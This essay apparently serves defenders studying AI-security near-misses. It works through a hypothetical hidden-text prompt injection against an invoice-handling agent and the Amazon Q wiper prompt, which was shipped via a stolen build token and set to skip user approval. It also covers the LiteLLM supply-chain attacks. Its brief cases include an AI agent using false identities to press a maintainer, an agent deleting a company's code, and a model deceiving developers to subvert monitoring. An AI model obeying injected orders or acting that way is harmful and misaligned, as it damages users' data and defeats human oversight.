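# Near-misses in AI system security: how to learn from an attack that failed by luck

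## What counts as a near-miss in AI security

A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because of a safeguard or by chance. An event that did cause harm or a breach is called an incident. The idea of a near-miss comes from industrial safety, with roots in accident models of the 1930s, and computer security practitioners adopted it much later. In AI security, a near-miss usually starts with an attacker trying to make an AI system leak data, destroy files or pass on malicious code. The attack gets partway and then fails, perhaps because a filter or permission setting blocked it, or because the attacker made a typing error.

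An organisation's definition of a near-miss determines which events it counts, investigates and reports. The definitions in use differ on whether lucky escapes count, and some exclude attacks on AI systems altogether.

### The path from entry to harm

Many of these attacks target agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands, sending mail or changing files. Collins (2026), in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*, reports that, according to the US standards institute NIST, agents plan and act on their own, can affect real-world systems, and are sometimes deployed with little or no oversight. For example, an agent in a firm's accounts department might read the incoming mail, file invoices and answer suppliers.

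Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them as if they came from its user. A stranger might send the accounts agent an invoice containing an order, in white text on a white background, to forward the last fifty invoices to an outside address. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the mail as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which part carries the user's authority. If the agent obeys, it sends the invoices using its own legitimate access, so the attacker never has to log in.

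A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software which others then install from a source they trust. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts an attempt from July 2026, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Had the code gone in, anyone who later installed the project could have received it. (The attacker here was itself an AI agent, and no outsider had told it to do this, which turns out to matter a good deal for one of the definitions below.)

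The attack on the accounts department has several stages, and it can fail at any of them. The invoice arrives, the model treats the hidden line as an order, the agent calls its mail tool, and the invoices reach the attacker. A mail filter may quarantine the message. The model may ignore the line, since developers train models to resist such orders. The firm may require a clerk to approve each outgoing message, or may allow traffic only to a fixed list of approved destinations, called an allowlist. These are designed safeguards, which the firm or its suppliers put in place and maintain to stop this kind of attack.

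But suppose none of these barriers works, and the mail goes nowhere because the attacker mistyped the receiving address. The typo is also a barrier, because it stood between the attack and the harm. The protection is accidental, since nobody put the typo there for that purpose, and the next attacker will probably spell the address correctly.

### Layers with holes

The usual picture of such a path comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who published what is now called the Swiss cheese model in 1990. Reason drew defences as slices of cheese, one behind another, each with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through every slice. Many of the holes are old, since poor training, weak supervision or a design flaw can persist in an organisation for years before a hazard passes through. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) contrasts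 the model with an older view of an accident as a row of dominoes, where removing one would have kept the rest standing. Reason's model spread after a decade of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, whose investigators came to think that individual operators' errors explained only a limited part of what had happened.

In this picture, a near-miss is an attack path that passes through some slices but not all of them. If the mail filter misses the hidden line and the model follows it, but the allowlist blocks the outgoing mail, the attack has passed two layers and stopped at the third. This is worth studying because the sequence up to that point is the same as in a successful theft, so the firm can learn how two of its defences fail without having its invoices stolen.

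Reason's picture needs some care when the hazard is a person, because an attacker, unlike leaking gas, looks for holes. Van Steen and colleagues make the related point that adversaries adapt their tactics. An attacker who works out why an attempt failed can fix the fault and try again. Accidental protection is also hard to fit into the picture, because the slices are an organisation's defences and an attacker's typing error is not one of them. Drawing the error as a slice would show five layers of defence in a system that has four.

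Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, raised a more radical objection. In 2004 she gave up event chains and treated accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints across a whole system, including its feedback loops and control actions. Her view has some force for AI agents. One model may read the hostile mail, decide what to do about it and carry out the decision, and a firm may well use a copy of that model as the monitor. A text that fools the model in one role has a fair chance of fooling it in the others, even if a diagram shows them as separate layers. The layered picture is still good enough to define a near-miss, so long as nobody assumes that the layers fail independently.

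### Four definitions and what they admit

Bair, Bellovin and colleagues (2018), in *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity “Near Misses”*, proposed a reporting system for computer security modelled on aviation's. Van Steen and colleagues define a near-miss as an event that stays short of a full incident because some of the controls worked and limited the damage. A practical reason to draw the line there is that a victim with at least one working control to show has less to fear for its reputation and can talk more openly, as Knake and colleagues argued in 2021.

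Taken literally, though, this wording excludes the closest calls, in which an attack gets past every control and fails only because of its own defect, so no control has contained it. In July 2025, for example, a syntax error stopped the attack on Amazon's coding assistant Q. The example given with the definition, in which a user clicks a link to a phishing site that turns out to be offline, also fits it poorly. Someone other than the user's employer, perhaps a hosting company, took the site down, and none of the employer's own controls stopped the click.

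The NIS2 Directive, the European Union's main cybersecurity law, includes attacks that failed by luck in its definition of a near-miss. Article 6, which Springlex's *Article 6 Definitions* reproduces, covers events that could have compromised the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services but were "successfully prevented from materialising" or "did not materialise". The second alternative does not require a working control, so it includes the typing error and the dead phishing site.

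Under NIS2, an event can stop being a near miss and become an incident before it causes any damage. ERA's *Incident*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, gives the directive's definition of an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If malicious code gets into a published release but fails to run, the software has lost its integrity, so the event is an incident even though no user has lost a file. An incident can also be significant without causing damage, because Article 23, in the official text on EUR-Lex, includes any incident that "is capable of causing" severe operational disruption or financial loss. The same article lists near misses separately from incidents. The directive deals less well with harm that leaves data and services intact, as when a hidden line of text causes the accounts agent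 to pay a false invoice through the proper channel.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" more widely, to cover both harm events and near misses. They define a near miss as an event that could have resulted in real-world harm but did not. They call this a working definition and do not claim that it is ready for practical use. A failed prompt injection would fit the definition but fall outside the paper's scope, because they exclude security incidents in which outsiders compromise the AI system. They consider only harms that the AI system causes, such as a case they cite in which one accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

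Other bodies disagree about whether to record events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts "near harm" events, while the OECD and the EU's AI Act require that harm has occurred. California's law on frontier AI falls in between. Under that law, a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert monitoring can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is harmed, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. The paper lists the boundary between incidents and near misses as an open problem.

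The newest definition comes from voluntary US guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. The NSA lists it as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so the term doesn't indicate how intelligent a system is. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

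According to the National Law Review, the guidance defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed action by one or more agents that compromises the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become such an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one". Neither definition requires harm, so on a plain reading, the agent that pressed the open-source maintainer had already caused a control incident when it went outside its task, even though the maintainer refused the code. A control near-miss therefore occurs earlier in the sequence of events than an ordinary near-miss.

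The most important qualifier is "uninstructed". The Vanguard USA reports that it covers only actions that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed. If an agent follows an adversary's instruction hidden in an invoice, the guidance treats its action as instructed. The same goes for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor.

Three variants of the invoice case show how much the four definitions differ. In the first, the agent follows a hidden instruction to email the invoices out, and the allowlist blocks the email. In the second, the allowlist fails, and the attack is stopped only by the attacker's typing error. In the third, there is no attacker. The agent tries to send the invoices to an outside website to convert their format, which nobody asked it to do, and the allowlist blocks the transfer.

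| Definition | Hidden order, allowlist blocks it | Hidden order, typing error defeats it | No attacker, allowlist blocks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bair and colleagues | Near-miss | Doubtful: no control worked | Near-miss |
| NIS2 | Near-miss | Near-miss | Near-miss |
| Wei and Heim | Fits the wording, outside the scope | Fits the wording, outside the scope | Near-miss |
| US practices | Not covered | Not covered | Near-miss, if a control incident was foreseeable or imminent |

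In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls the American exclusion a blind spot for the companies that end up as victims. There is still a case for the exclusion, because an agent that departs from its task unprompted calls for a different investigation from one that obeys a planted order. The first suggests a fault in the agent's training or supervision, and the second suggests an intruder. However, the mail tool's log may show the same attempt and the same block in both cases, so the firm cannot tell which kind of event it has until it traces where the instruction came from.

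A failed prompt injection therefore remains a matter for ordinary cybersecurity, which has its own vocabulary. NIST's glossary entry for *security incident* covers any occurrence that "actually or potentially jeopardizes" an information system, so a failed attack can already count as an incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its general incident guide to AI and is considering a part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. The tools may need adapting too, since participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop found that conventional monitoring of networks and devices may not detect prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

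### Blocked attacks, vulnerabilities and small harms

A definition as broad as the one in NIS2 would count every spam message with a malicious attachment as a near-miss, because each could have compromised something. Filters stop such messages constantly, so the term would be useless for deciding what to investigate. A workable test, based on Reason's picture, is whether the attack got past a barrier that should have stopped it. A hidden instruction that the mail filter quarantines is a routine blocked attack, but it becomes a near-miss if it passes the filter and the agent starts to act on it.

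Van Steen and colleagues draw the line less strictly. They sort near-misses by whether a person or a system intervened, and whether actively or passively, and they include cases where an employee recognises a phishing mail and deletes it. That is defensible if the mail had already slipped past a filter. The test also works poorly for a firm with a single safeguard. An attack stopped by that safeguard has passed none, yet it was one failure away from success. Such a firm should consider how many safeguards still stood between the attack and the harm, as well as how many had already failed.

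A vulnerability is a condition, while a near-miss is an event. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* uses "vulnerability" for an attacker's ability to co-opt or undermine an agent. Wei and Heim likewise separate hazards, and the situations that expose them, from incidents, and call them "issues". A researcher who finds in a test account that hidden text can steer the accounts agent has found a vulnerability. If the firm then finds in its logs that a stranger tried the same thing in March and failed, it also has a near-miss, which is more urgent because someone outside the firm evidently knows about the vulnerability.

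An attack that does even a small amount of harm is an incident. If the agent forwards one invoice before the allowlist blocks the other forty-nine, the firm has had an incident, not a near-miss. Even specialists use the term loosely. Van Steen and colleagues class the Bangladesh Bank robbery of 2016 as a near-miss, although some of the money was stolen. The thieves tried to take nearly a billion dollars through fraudulent payment messages, until an employee at Deutsche Bank queried the misspelling "fandation" and so prevented further losses of some $850–870 million. Van Steen and colleagues also include WannaCry, the ransomware outbreak of 2017, which the researcher Marcus Hutchins halted by registering an internet domain that the malware queried. WannaCry was an incident for the organisations whose files it had already encrypted, and a near-miss only for those it would have reached next.

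The same event can be an incident for one party and a near-miss for another, so it helps to specify which harm is meant and who it affects. If a published release contains malicious code that was meant to delete customers' files but never runs, the publisher has had an incident, because someone altered its software, while the customers have had a near-miss. A publisher that records the event only as an incident will repair its release process but may never ask why the files survived.

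## The Amazon Q attack of July 2025, stopped by a syntax error

In July 2025, an outsider inserted malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS then sent that code to customers in an official update. The code was meant to make the assistant delete customers' files and cloud resources, but it failed because of a syntax error, a mistake in the form of the code such as a missing bracket. AWS says no customer lost anything.

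AWS did not cause the error, so this is a clear example of accidental protection. The case is also easier to study than most because AWS develops the assistant in public. Q Developer is an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and its source code is on GitHub, where anyone can read it and suggest changes. GitHub keeps a dated record of those changes, which outsiders used to check AWS's account.

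### From the build system to the customer's machine

AWS used CodeBuild, its service for compiling and testing software, to automatically build pull requests (suggested code changes) to the extension. CodeBuild held a token, which works like a password, for the repository that contains the source code. In *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (bulletin AWS-2025-016), AWS (2025) explains that a stranger's pull request could expose this token during a build. An attacker took the tokens for two repositories this way, one for the Visual Studio Code tools and one for a .NET software kit.

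Two barriers should have stopped the theft. The first was a filter that lets only trusted people's pull requests start a build. CodeBuild offered such filters, but the attacker's build evidently ran, so the filter was either missing or set up incorrectly. (*CodeBreach*, a later study by the cloud-security firm Wiz, describes the project only as misconfigured.) The second barrier, the separation between the token and the code under test, also failed.

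The theft would have mattered much less if the token had granted only read permission. AWS concedes in its main bulletin on the attack, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (AWS-2025-015, 2025), that the token was "inappropriately scoped". Anyone who held it could change the source code.

On 13 July the attacker added two malicious changes to the repository. A second person should have read them first, and accounts differ on whether anyone did. *Amazon's AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025), an opinion column published by Advisor Perspectives, says Amazon approved the attacker's pull request without spotting the malicious commands. According to AWS, the attacker committed the code with the stolen token, which suggests that no reviewer saw it. AWS's version is more likely because it also explains the attacker's boast of having received "admin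 credentials on a silver platter", which would be an odd way to describe an approved pull request.

If AWS is right, the attack never tested human review, because AWS had no rule forcing every change through it. Matt Moore of the security firm Chainguard suggests in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* that robust branch protections, which block unapproved changes to the main code, might have made the attack impossible. Teaching reviewers to spot a hostile prompt would not stop a change that bypasses them.

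AWS's release process then automatically packaged the code into version 1.84.0, four days after the attacker had added it. Comparing the release with the changes AWS's developers had approved should have exposed the code. *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that the version passed Amazon's verification, so this barrier failed, although the bulletins don't describe what the verification involved. Customers could do little at this stage because the update came from the genuine publisher through Microsoft's extension marketplace and, according to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*, reached users' systems automatically.

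When a user opened the editor, the injected code tried to start Q's command-line tool, a form of the assistant that runs in a text terminal, and give it an instruction in plain English. The instruction was to return the computer to a "near-factory state" by deleting the user's files, then to find the user's AWS accounts and use them to shut down servers, empty storage and remove other users. The attacker had also set the tool to act without asking the user's permission, so the approval step could not have stopped the attack.

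According to AWS's entry for CVE-2025-8217 in the public register of software vulnerabilities, reproduced by GCVE (2025), the injected code ran when the extension started, but the syntax error prevented it from successfully calling the command-line tool. The attack therefore ran on customers' machines but failed at the step that would have delivered its instructions to the assistant. Many accounts say the code never ran, and the main bulletin gives the same impression.

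The attack never tested the barriers beyond that step. The model might have refused the order. Some users may not have had the command-line tool, and others may have had cloud accounts with too few permissions to delete much. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first press report, described the actual risk of wiped computers as low. That may be right, but no model ever received the instruction. AWS reports that it inspected the code, but neither bulletin mentions correcting the error and rerunning the attack in isolation. The public evidence therefore shows that the syntax error stopped the attack, but not whether the other barriers would have.

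### The dates and the number of users

Secondary sources give different times for these events. The times below come from AWS's bulletins, the CVE entry and Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, which uses GitHub's records.

| Time (UTC), July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 and 20:30 | The attacker adds the malicious changes |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
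| 18 July, 23:21 | A change with three reviewers removes malicious code from the repository |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 without the malicious code |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media's story appears |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin (the evening of 23 July in Seattle) |
| 26 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes the revised bulletin (the evening of 25 July in Seattle) |
| 30 July, 00:34 | The CVE entry appears |

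The date of the theft is missing because nobody outside AWS knows it. The attacker mentioned a pull request in late June. Zenity Labs found no June activity in the repository by the account that later added the malicious changes. But the attacker also mentioned using "a random account", so the pull request could have come from another account.

*Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) says Amazon learned of the problem on 23 July and released the clean version the next day. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* dates the bulletin to 19 July, which is when the clean version was actually released. These errors matter because they hide the fact that the repository's maintainers removed the code about five days before AWS told customers anything.

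Version 1.84.0 is usually said to have been available for two days, which is a fair approximation. It was the newest version for about 31 and a half hours, and anyone who installed it in that time kept the malicious code until they updated.

The number of people who received version 1.84.0 is unknown. PC Gamer's *Hacker claims to have exposed Amazon's 'AI security theater'* gives 927,289 installations, and other reports give 950,000 or "nearly one million". SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives more than 964,000 and explains that this is the number of installations since the extension first appeared on the marketplace. That total covers every version, so it reveals almost nothing about how many people received 1.84.0. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code compromised* reports that Amazon has not disclosed that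 figure and cites an estimate of tens of thousands, which seems to rest on the extension's general popularity.

### Three versions of one bulletin

In the first version of its bulletin, on the evening of 23 July, AWS wrote that, according to researchers, someone had "attempted" an unapproved change to the code. It added, "This issue did not affect any production services or end-users." A reader would have taken this for a routine blocked attack.

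By the time of Toulas's report on 25 July, AWS had changed its wording. It now credited "a deeper forensic analysis" with finding the malicious change, and assured users that the code had the wrong format and would not run. That evening AWS revised the bulletin again to say that the code had been "distributed with the extension but was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error".

The first text was wrong about the attempt, since the change had succeeded and AWS had shipped it. Its claim about end-users is true if "affect" means causing data loss, but false if it includes running a stranger's code on somebody's computer. The bulletin's writers may not yet have learned what the maintainers had removed on 18 July, or they may have chosen the mildest reading of what they knew, and the published record doesn't show which.

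In either case, AWS classified the event by its outcome before publishing an account of how far the attack got. This mistake is easy to make early on, because a company can see on the first day that nobody has complained but needs longer to reconstruct the path of the attack. AWS could have written that it had shipped unapproved code, had replaced the affected version and did not yet know whether the code had run, and then added to that statement later without having to retract it.

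The classification also affected what customers heard about their own machines. SC Media reports that on 23 July the bulletin said customers must update, while a spokesperson called the newest version "an added precaution". Two days later, AWS wrote that all installations of version 1.84.0 should be taken out of use.

Meanwhile, Amazon's first account had spread. *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), a notice from JFrog's security research team, repeated Amazon's claim that the attack had hit no users. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), went further and credited "safeguards" with preventing the damage. The attacker's syntax error prevented it, not a safeguard, so anyone who counts cases in that monitor to see how well safeguards work will wrongly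 count this one as a success.

The syntax error also lowered the severity rating. AWS called the script "inert" in the title of the CVE entry and rated it 5.1 out of 10 on the current scoring system and 4.0 on the older one, both "medium". Those scores are correct for code that does nothing, because AWS entered a low effect on the integrity of the user's system and none on its availability. Had the code worked, both effects would have been high, and the older formula would have given 7.7, which is "high". The error therefore cut the older score by nearly half, and a security team that sorts its work by severity would have put this entry well down the list.

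### A mistake or a warning

The attacker gave a different explanation. They told 404 Media that the code was "a wiper designed to be defective as a warning" and that they wanted to see whether Amazon would admit to its bad security.

Some evidence supports this. The attacker's claim was published on the morning of 23 July, before AWS had publicly mentioned any fault in the code, so the attacker apparently knew about the defect, or at least knew that the code had failed. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told The Stack that the attacker had studied the release process with some care and could have put a backdoor on the machine of every developer who used these tools, yet chose to "create a scene". The Stack calls the error "likely intentional". Someone that careful could also have tested the code on their own computer first.

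The main reason to doubt that the defect was deliberate is that the attacker benefits from saying so. Someone whose wiper failed looks better as a prankster than as an incompetent vandal, and may hope for more lenient treatment from a prosecutor. The instruction was also oddly thorough for a warning, as it even called for a log of what it deleted. A deliberate defect seems plausible, but the file can't show whether the syntax error was intentional.

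The customers kept their files because the attacker broke the code, either on purpose or by mistake. AWS could not have tested or maintained either form of protection, and neither would have carried over to the next person who obtained the token. As iTnews points out, the same access would have allowed an attacker to run deletion commands directly or install software that steals information, without using an AI assistant.

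The attacker's motive matters to AWS because it affects what that person might do next. Someone who made a mistake may correct it and return, whereas someone who wanted to embarrass Amazon had already succeeded. But the barriers that failed are equally weak whatever the motive was.

### The reaction and the repairs

Much of the criticism concerned Amazon's silence more than the code. *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, by Kevin McLaughlin for The Information, noted that an earlier advisory would have let customers check their computers immediately. It also reported a former AWS manager's view that the lack of communication was arguably the bigger misstep. Corey Quinn, who writes about Amazon's cloud at Last Week in AWS, translated the company's statement as "We got lucky this time" and objected to learning of the attack from the press.

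Quinn also asked how AWS could know that no customer had lost data, when the only log of any deletions would have been on the customers' own machines. The question was fair on 23 July, but the revised bulletin answers much of it. AWS published a digital fingerprint for version 1.84.0, and if every copy contained the same faulty call, AWS could learn a lot about all of them by inspecting one. This covers only the code that AWS found, so it doesn't rule out that the attacker did something else with the tokens.

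That gap prompted the questions Bargury put to AWS through The Stack. He asked when the attacker took the tokens and which pull requests were involved, what else the tokens gave access to, which repositories had the weakness and for how long, what AWS had asked GitHub to delete, and how it had found the intrusion. He asked about deletion because AWS appeared to be removing traces of the attacker's activity from GitHub. Taking down hostile material can be justified, but outsiders then have to rely on whatever third-party archives happened to save. AWS's bulletins only partly answer these questions. In December 2025, an AWS spokesperson still told Lazzaro that the attack had affected no customer resources, and pointed to the July bulletin.

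AWS repaired several of the barriers. It replaced the stolen credentials, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and added protections to CodeBuild that make tokens harder to extract. It also advised customers to stop automatically building pull requests from strangers, or to use a filter to limit automatic builds to trusted people. It recommended removing any write permissions that a build doesn't need.

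The attack prompted Wiz's researchers to check how other projects used those filters. In August 2025 they found four more AWS repositories whose filters had a fault that let an outsider through, and they took control of one of them, a software kit for JavaScript. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain this kit, and AWS's management console uses it. The researchers also found that the July protection for tokens did not cover one process. The same route as in the Q attack was therefore open a month later in far more important software.

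AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours of Wiz's report. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (January 2026) attributes the faults to mistakes in the individual projects, not in CodeBuild itself. AWS also said it had now audited all its other open-source repositories on GitHub and had found no sign in its logs that anyone except the researchers had used the fault. The July bulletins mention no audit that broad. If AWS did one after the Q attack, it missed these four repositories.

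## Designed safeguards and accidental protection

A customer whose files survive an attack can't tell from the files whether a safeguard blocked it or the attacker botched it. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to examine whatever stood in the attack's way, and four questions help with that:

1. Was it there for this purpose?
2. Does the defender control it?
3. Has anyone tested it against this attack?
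4. Would it hold if the attacker corrected the mistake and tried again?

No standards body has adopted these questions as a test. They combine safety engineering's idea of a barrier with computer security's assumption that the attacker will return.

It matters whether a protection was intended, because people maintain what they put in place deliberately. Suppose the hidden instruction in the invoice fails because the accounts agent reads its mail through an old PDF converter that drops white text. Nobody chose the converter for security, so when the firm buys a better one, nobody will realize that the purchase removes a safeguard. A mail filter can also become less effective, but someone is responsible for noticing when it does.

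What the firm can do next depends on how much control it has over whatever stopped the attack. It can tighten its own allowlist, read the logs and check whether someone has switched the list off. It has no control over whether an attacker makes a spelling mistake, and only limited control over a filter that its mail provider runs.

Safeguards need testing because even deliberate ones can fail, like the faulty build filters that Wiz found at AWS. An attack doesn't test a barrier it never reaches, such as the model behind Amazon Q. When a safeguard does stop an attack, it has been tested against only that version of the attack.

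Asking whether the attacker could correct the failure distinguishes a typing error from the allowlist. The attacker can fix a mistyped address, but the allowlist should still block the correct one because it isn't on the list either.

An accidental protection can be more reliable than a designed one. Imagine that the accounts computer has no route to the public internet because the firm never paid to connect that building. Nobody designed this as protection, yet it would stop the corrected attack as well as the original. The firm should adopt it as a safeguard by recording that its security now depends on the missing connection and making someone responsible for keeping the computer offline. A filter that searches for the exact words "forward the last fifty invoices" is deliberate, is under the firm's control and has stopped one real attack, but an attacker can get past it by using a synonym.

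So adding the answers up into a score makes little sense. If a corrected attack would succeed, the firm should plan its repairs as though this one had succeeded, however favorable the other answers are.

### Human or system, active or passive

Van Steen and colleagues combine their two distinctions, human or system and active or passive, into four groups of near-misses.

In a human active near-miss, someone notices the attack and steps in, as when a security analyst disconnects suspicious devices from the network. In a human passive one, someone doesn't take a step that the attack needed. Their example is an employee who believes a phishing email but is about to go into a meeting, and later forgets to answer it. Antivirus software isolating a file is a system active near-miss. In a system passive one, the technology doesn't behave as the attacker expected, perhaps because it crashed for an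 unrelated reason or missed an update. This group also includes attacks that fail because the malware itself has a bug, such as the Amazon Q attack.

The passive groups are the more original part of the scheme. They cover events in which no alarm sounded and nobody intervened. Van Steen and colleagues argue that leaving these events out would bias learning towards visible actions, and warn that a passive outcome may reflect "merely temporary luck". However, a firm can't tell from an event's group whether it was lucky, as some of their own examples show when the four questions are applied to them.

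| What stopped the attack | Group | There for this purpose? | Defender controls it? | Tested against this attack? | Holds after a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee refuses to skip a second sign-off | Human passive | Yes | Yes | Yes, by this attempt | Probably |
| An employee forgets to answer a phishing mail | Human passive | No | No | No | No |
| A researcher registers the domain that WannaCry queried | Human active | No | No | Not beforehand | No |
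| Antivirus software isolates a file | System active | Yes | Yes | Yes, by this attempt | Depends on how it recognises the file |
| The malware needs a newer version of a program | System passive | No | Partly | No | No |

Many firms require a second person to approve a bank transfer or a change to a supplier's details. When an employee refuses to skip this step despite pressure, van Steen and colleagues classify the result as passive, because the employee prevented harm by not taking a risky action. They also classify a forgotten phishing email as passive, though it might have worked if the employee had been less busy. But the firm wrote the approval rule to stop fraudulent payments, and it can train people to follow the rule and check that they do. A firm that treated all passive results as luck would undervalue one of its better controls.

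Marcus Hutchins halted the WannaCry malware by registering a domain that triggered its kill switch. He registered the domain deliberately, so the case counts as active, but he later said he hadn't known that this would stop the malware. The kill switch was part of the attackers' code, so they could have removed it, and the organisations that escaped had no control over it.

Van Steen and colleagues suggest starting with active near-misses, because it is easier to monitor and encourage an action than the absence of one. That is reasonable for a firm deciding what to observe, but it means the firm will look last at events like the Amazon Q attack, in which every safeguard the attack met failed. Their scheme is better suited to finding near-misses than to judging how close they were.

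### A bug that exposed the malware

An attacker's mistake may reveal an attack without stopping it, and only after some of the harm has happened. Users of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway through which developers send requests to different AI models, were lucky in this limited way in March 2026.

The attack began with a safeguard, the popular vulnerability scanner Trivy, which LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. A criminal group, TeamPCP, had published a compromised version of Trivy on 19 March and used it to steal the tokens that LiteLLM used to publish releases. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that made the theft possible. All the build steps shared one environment, long-lived release credentials were stored in it, and the build did not specify which version of Trivy to install.

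On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public package index for the Python programming language. Both versions stole passwords and keys. The second, 1.82.8, also contained a file that ran every time Python started. Each run started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, until the machine stopped responding. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware.

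One of the machines belonged to Callum McMahon, a FutureSearch researcher who had not knowingly installed LiteLLM. A plug-in for his code editor fetched it minutes after the attackers uploaded it. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* quotes his account of a laptop with 48 GB of memory "stuttering hard" until he had to force it to restart. FutureSearch traced the cause and reported the package to PyPI, which quarantined it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought that without the bug the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer and done much more damage.

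He is probably right, judging by a partial comparison with the attackers' other release. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) shows that version 1.82.7 had no such startup file, so it couldn't have frozen a laptop this way. It went up 13 minutes before the noisier 1.82.8, but FutureSearch added it to its public warning only after publishing the warning about 1.82.8. That head start is too short to show how long the quiet version would have lasted on its own.

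The answer to all four questions is "no" for the LiteLLM bug, as it is for the Amazon syntax error, but the bug protected different people. The Amazon error saved the files of customers who had already installed the malicious code. The LiteLLM bug helped people who would have installed the code later that day, while those who had already installed it were exposed. LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, and InfoQ reports more than 40,000 downloads.

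The scale of the exposure became clearer in August. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the security firm Hudson Rock obtained an archive of 433,909 stolen files and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security firm, found nearly the same number of organisations in a separate dataset, but stressed that it was counting exposure, not confirmed breaches. For those organisations, the March attack was an incident rather than a near-miss.

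On 21 October 2026, an attacker got another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, onto PyPI for a little under two hours. Like the March malware, it ran whenever Python started, but it didn't have the March fault. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*, which reports an analysis by GMO Flatt Security, describes a setting that kept the malware from running twice and a marker file that recorded whether it had already collected a machine's secrets.

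GMO Flatt Security treats the two attacks as separate, and *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes the October attacker as unidentified, so it isn't clear that the March attackers fixed their own bug. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP over the earlier campaign. For the question about correction, it doesn't matter who wrote the second program, because someone attacked the same project in much the same way without the mistake, and nothing about the March escape protected the project the second time. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, and within hours the attacker was testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud. By late October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

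The October attack also tested the safeguards that LiteLLM had added after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists several, including a private repository for releases, signed software images and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. LiteLLM chose and controlled these safeguards, yet it concedes that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A signature shows which pipeline produced a package, so it would have helped users detect the March releases, which the attackers had uploaded from outside the normal process. It did not help once an attacker could issue commands to the pipeline itself.

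Martin traces that access to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally made public in May. LiteLLM noticed at the time and took the file down but never revoked the key, which still worked in October.

### An outsider who noticed half a second

In the XZ Utils case of 2024, the warning sign was so slight that most people would have ignored it. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools found on most Linux systems. Two versions released that February and March contained a backdoor. On some systems, it would have let whoever held the right key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it after spending more than two years earning the maintainer's trust.

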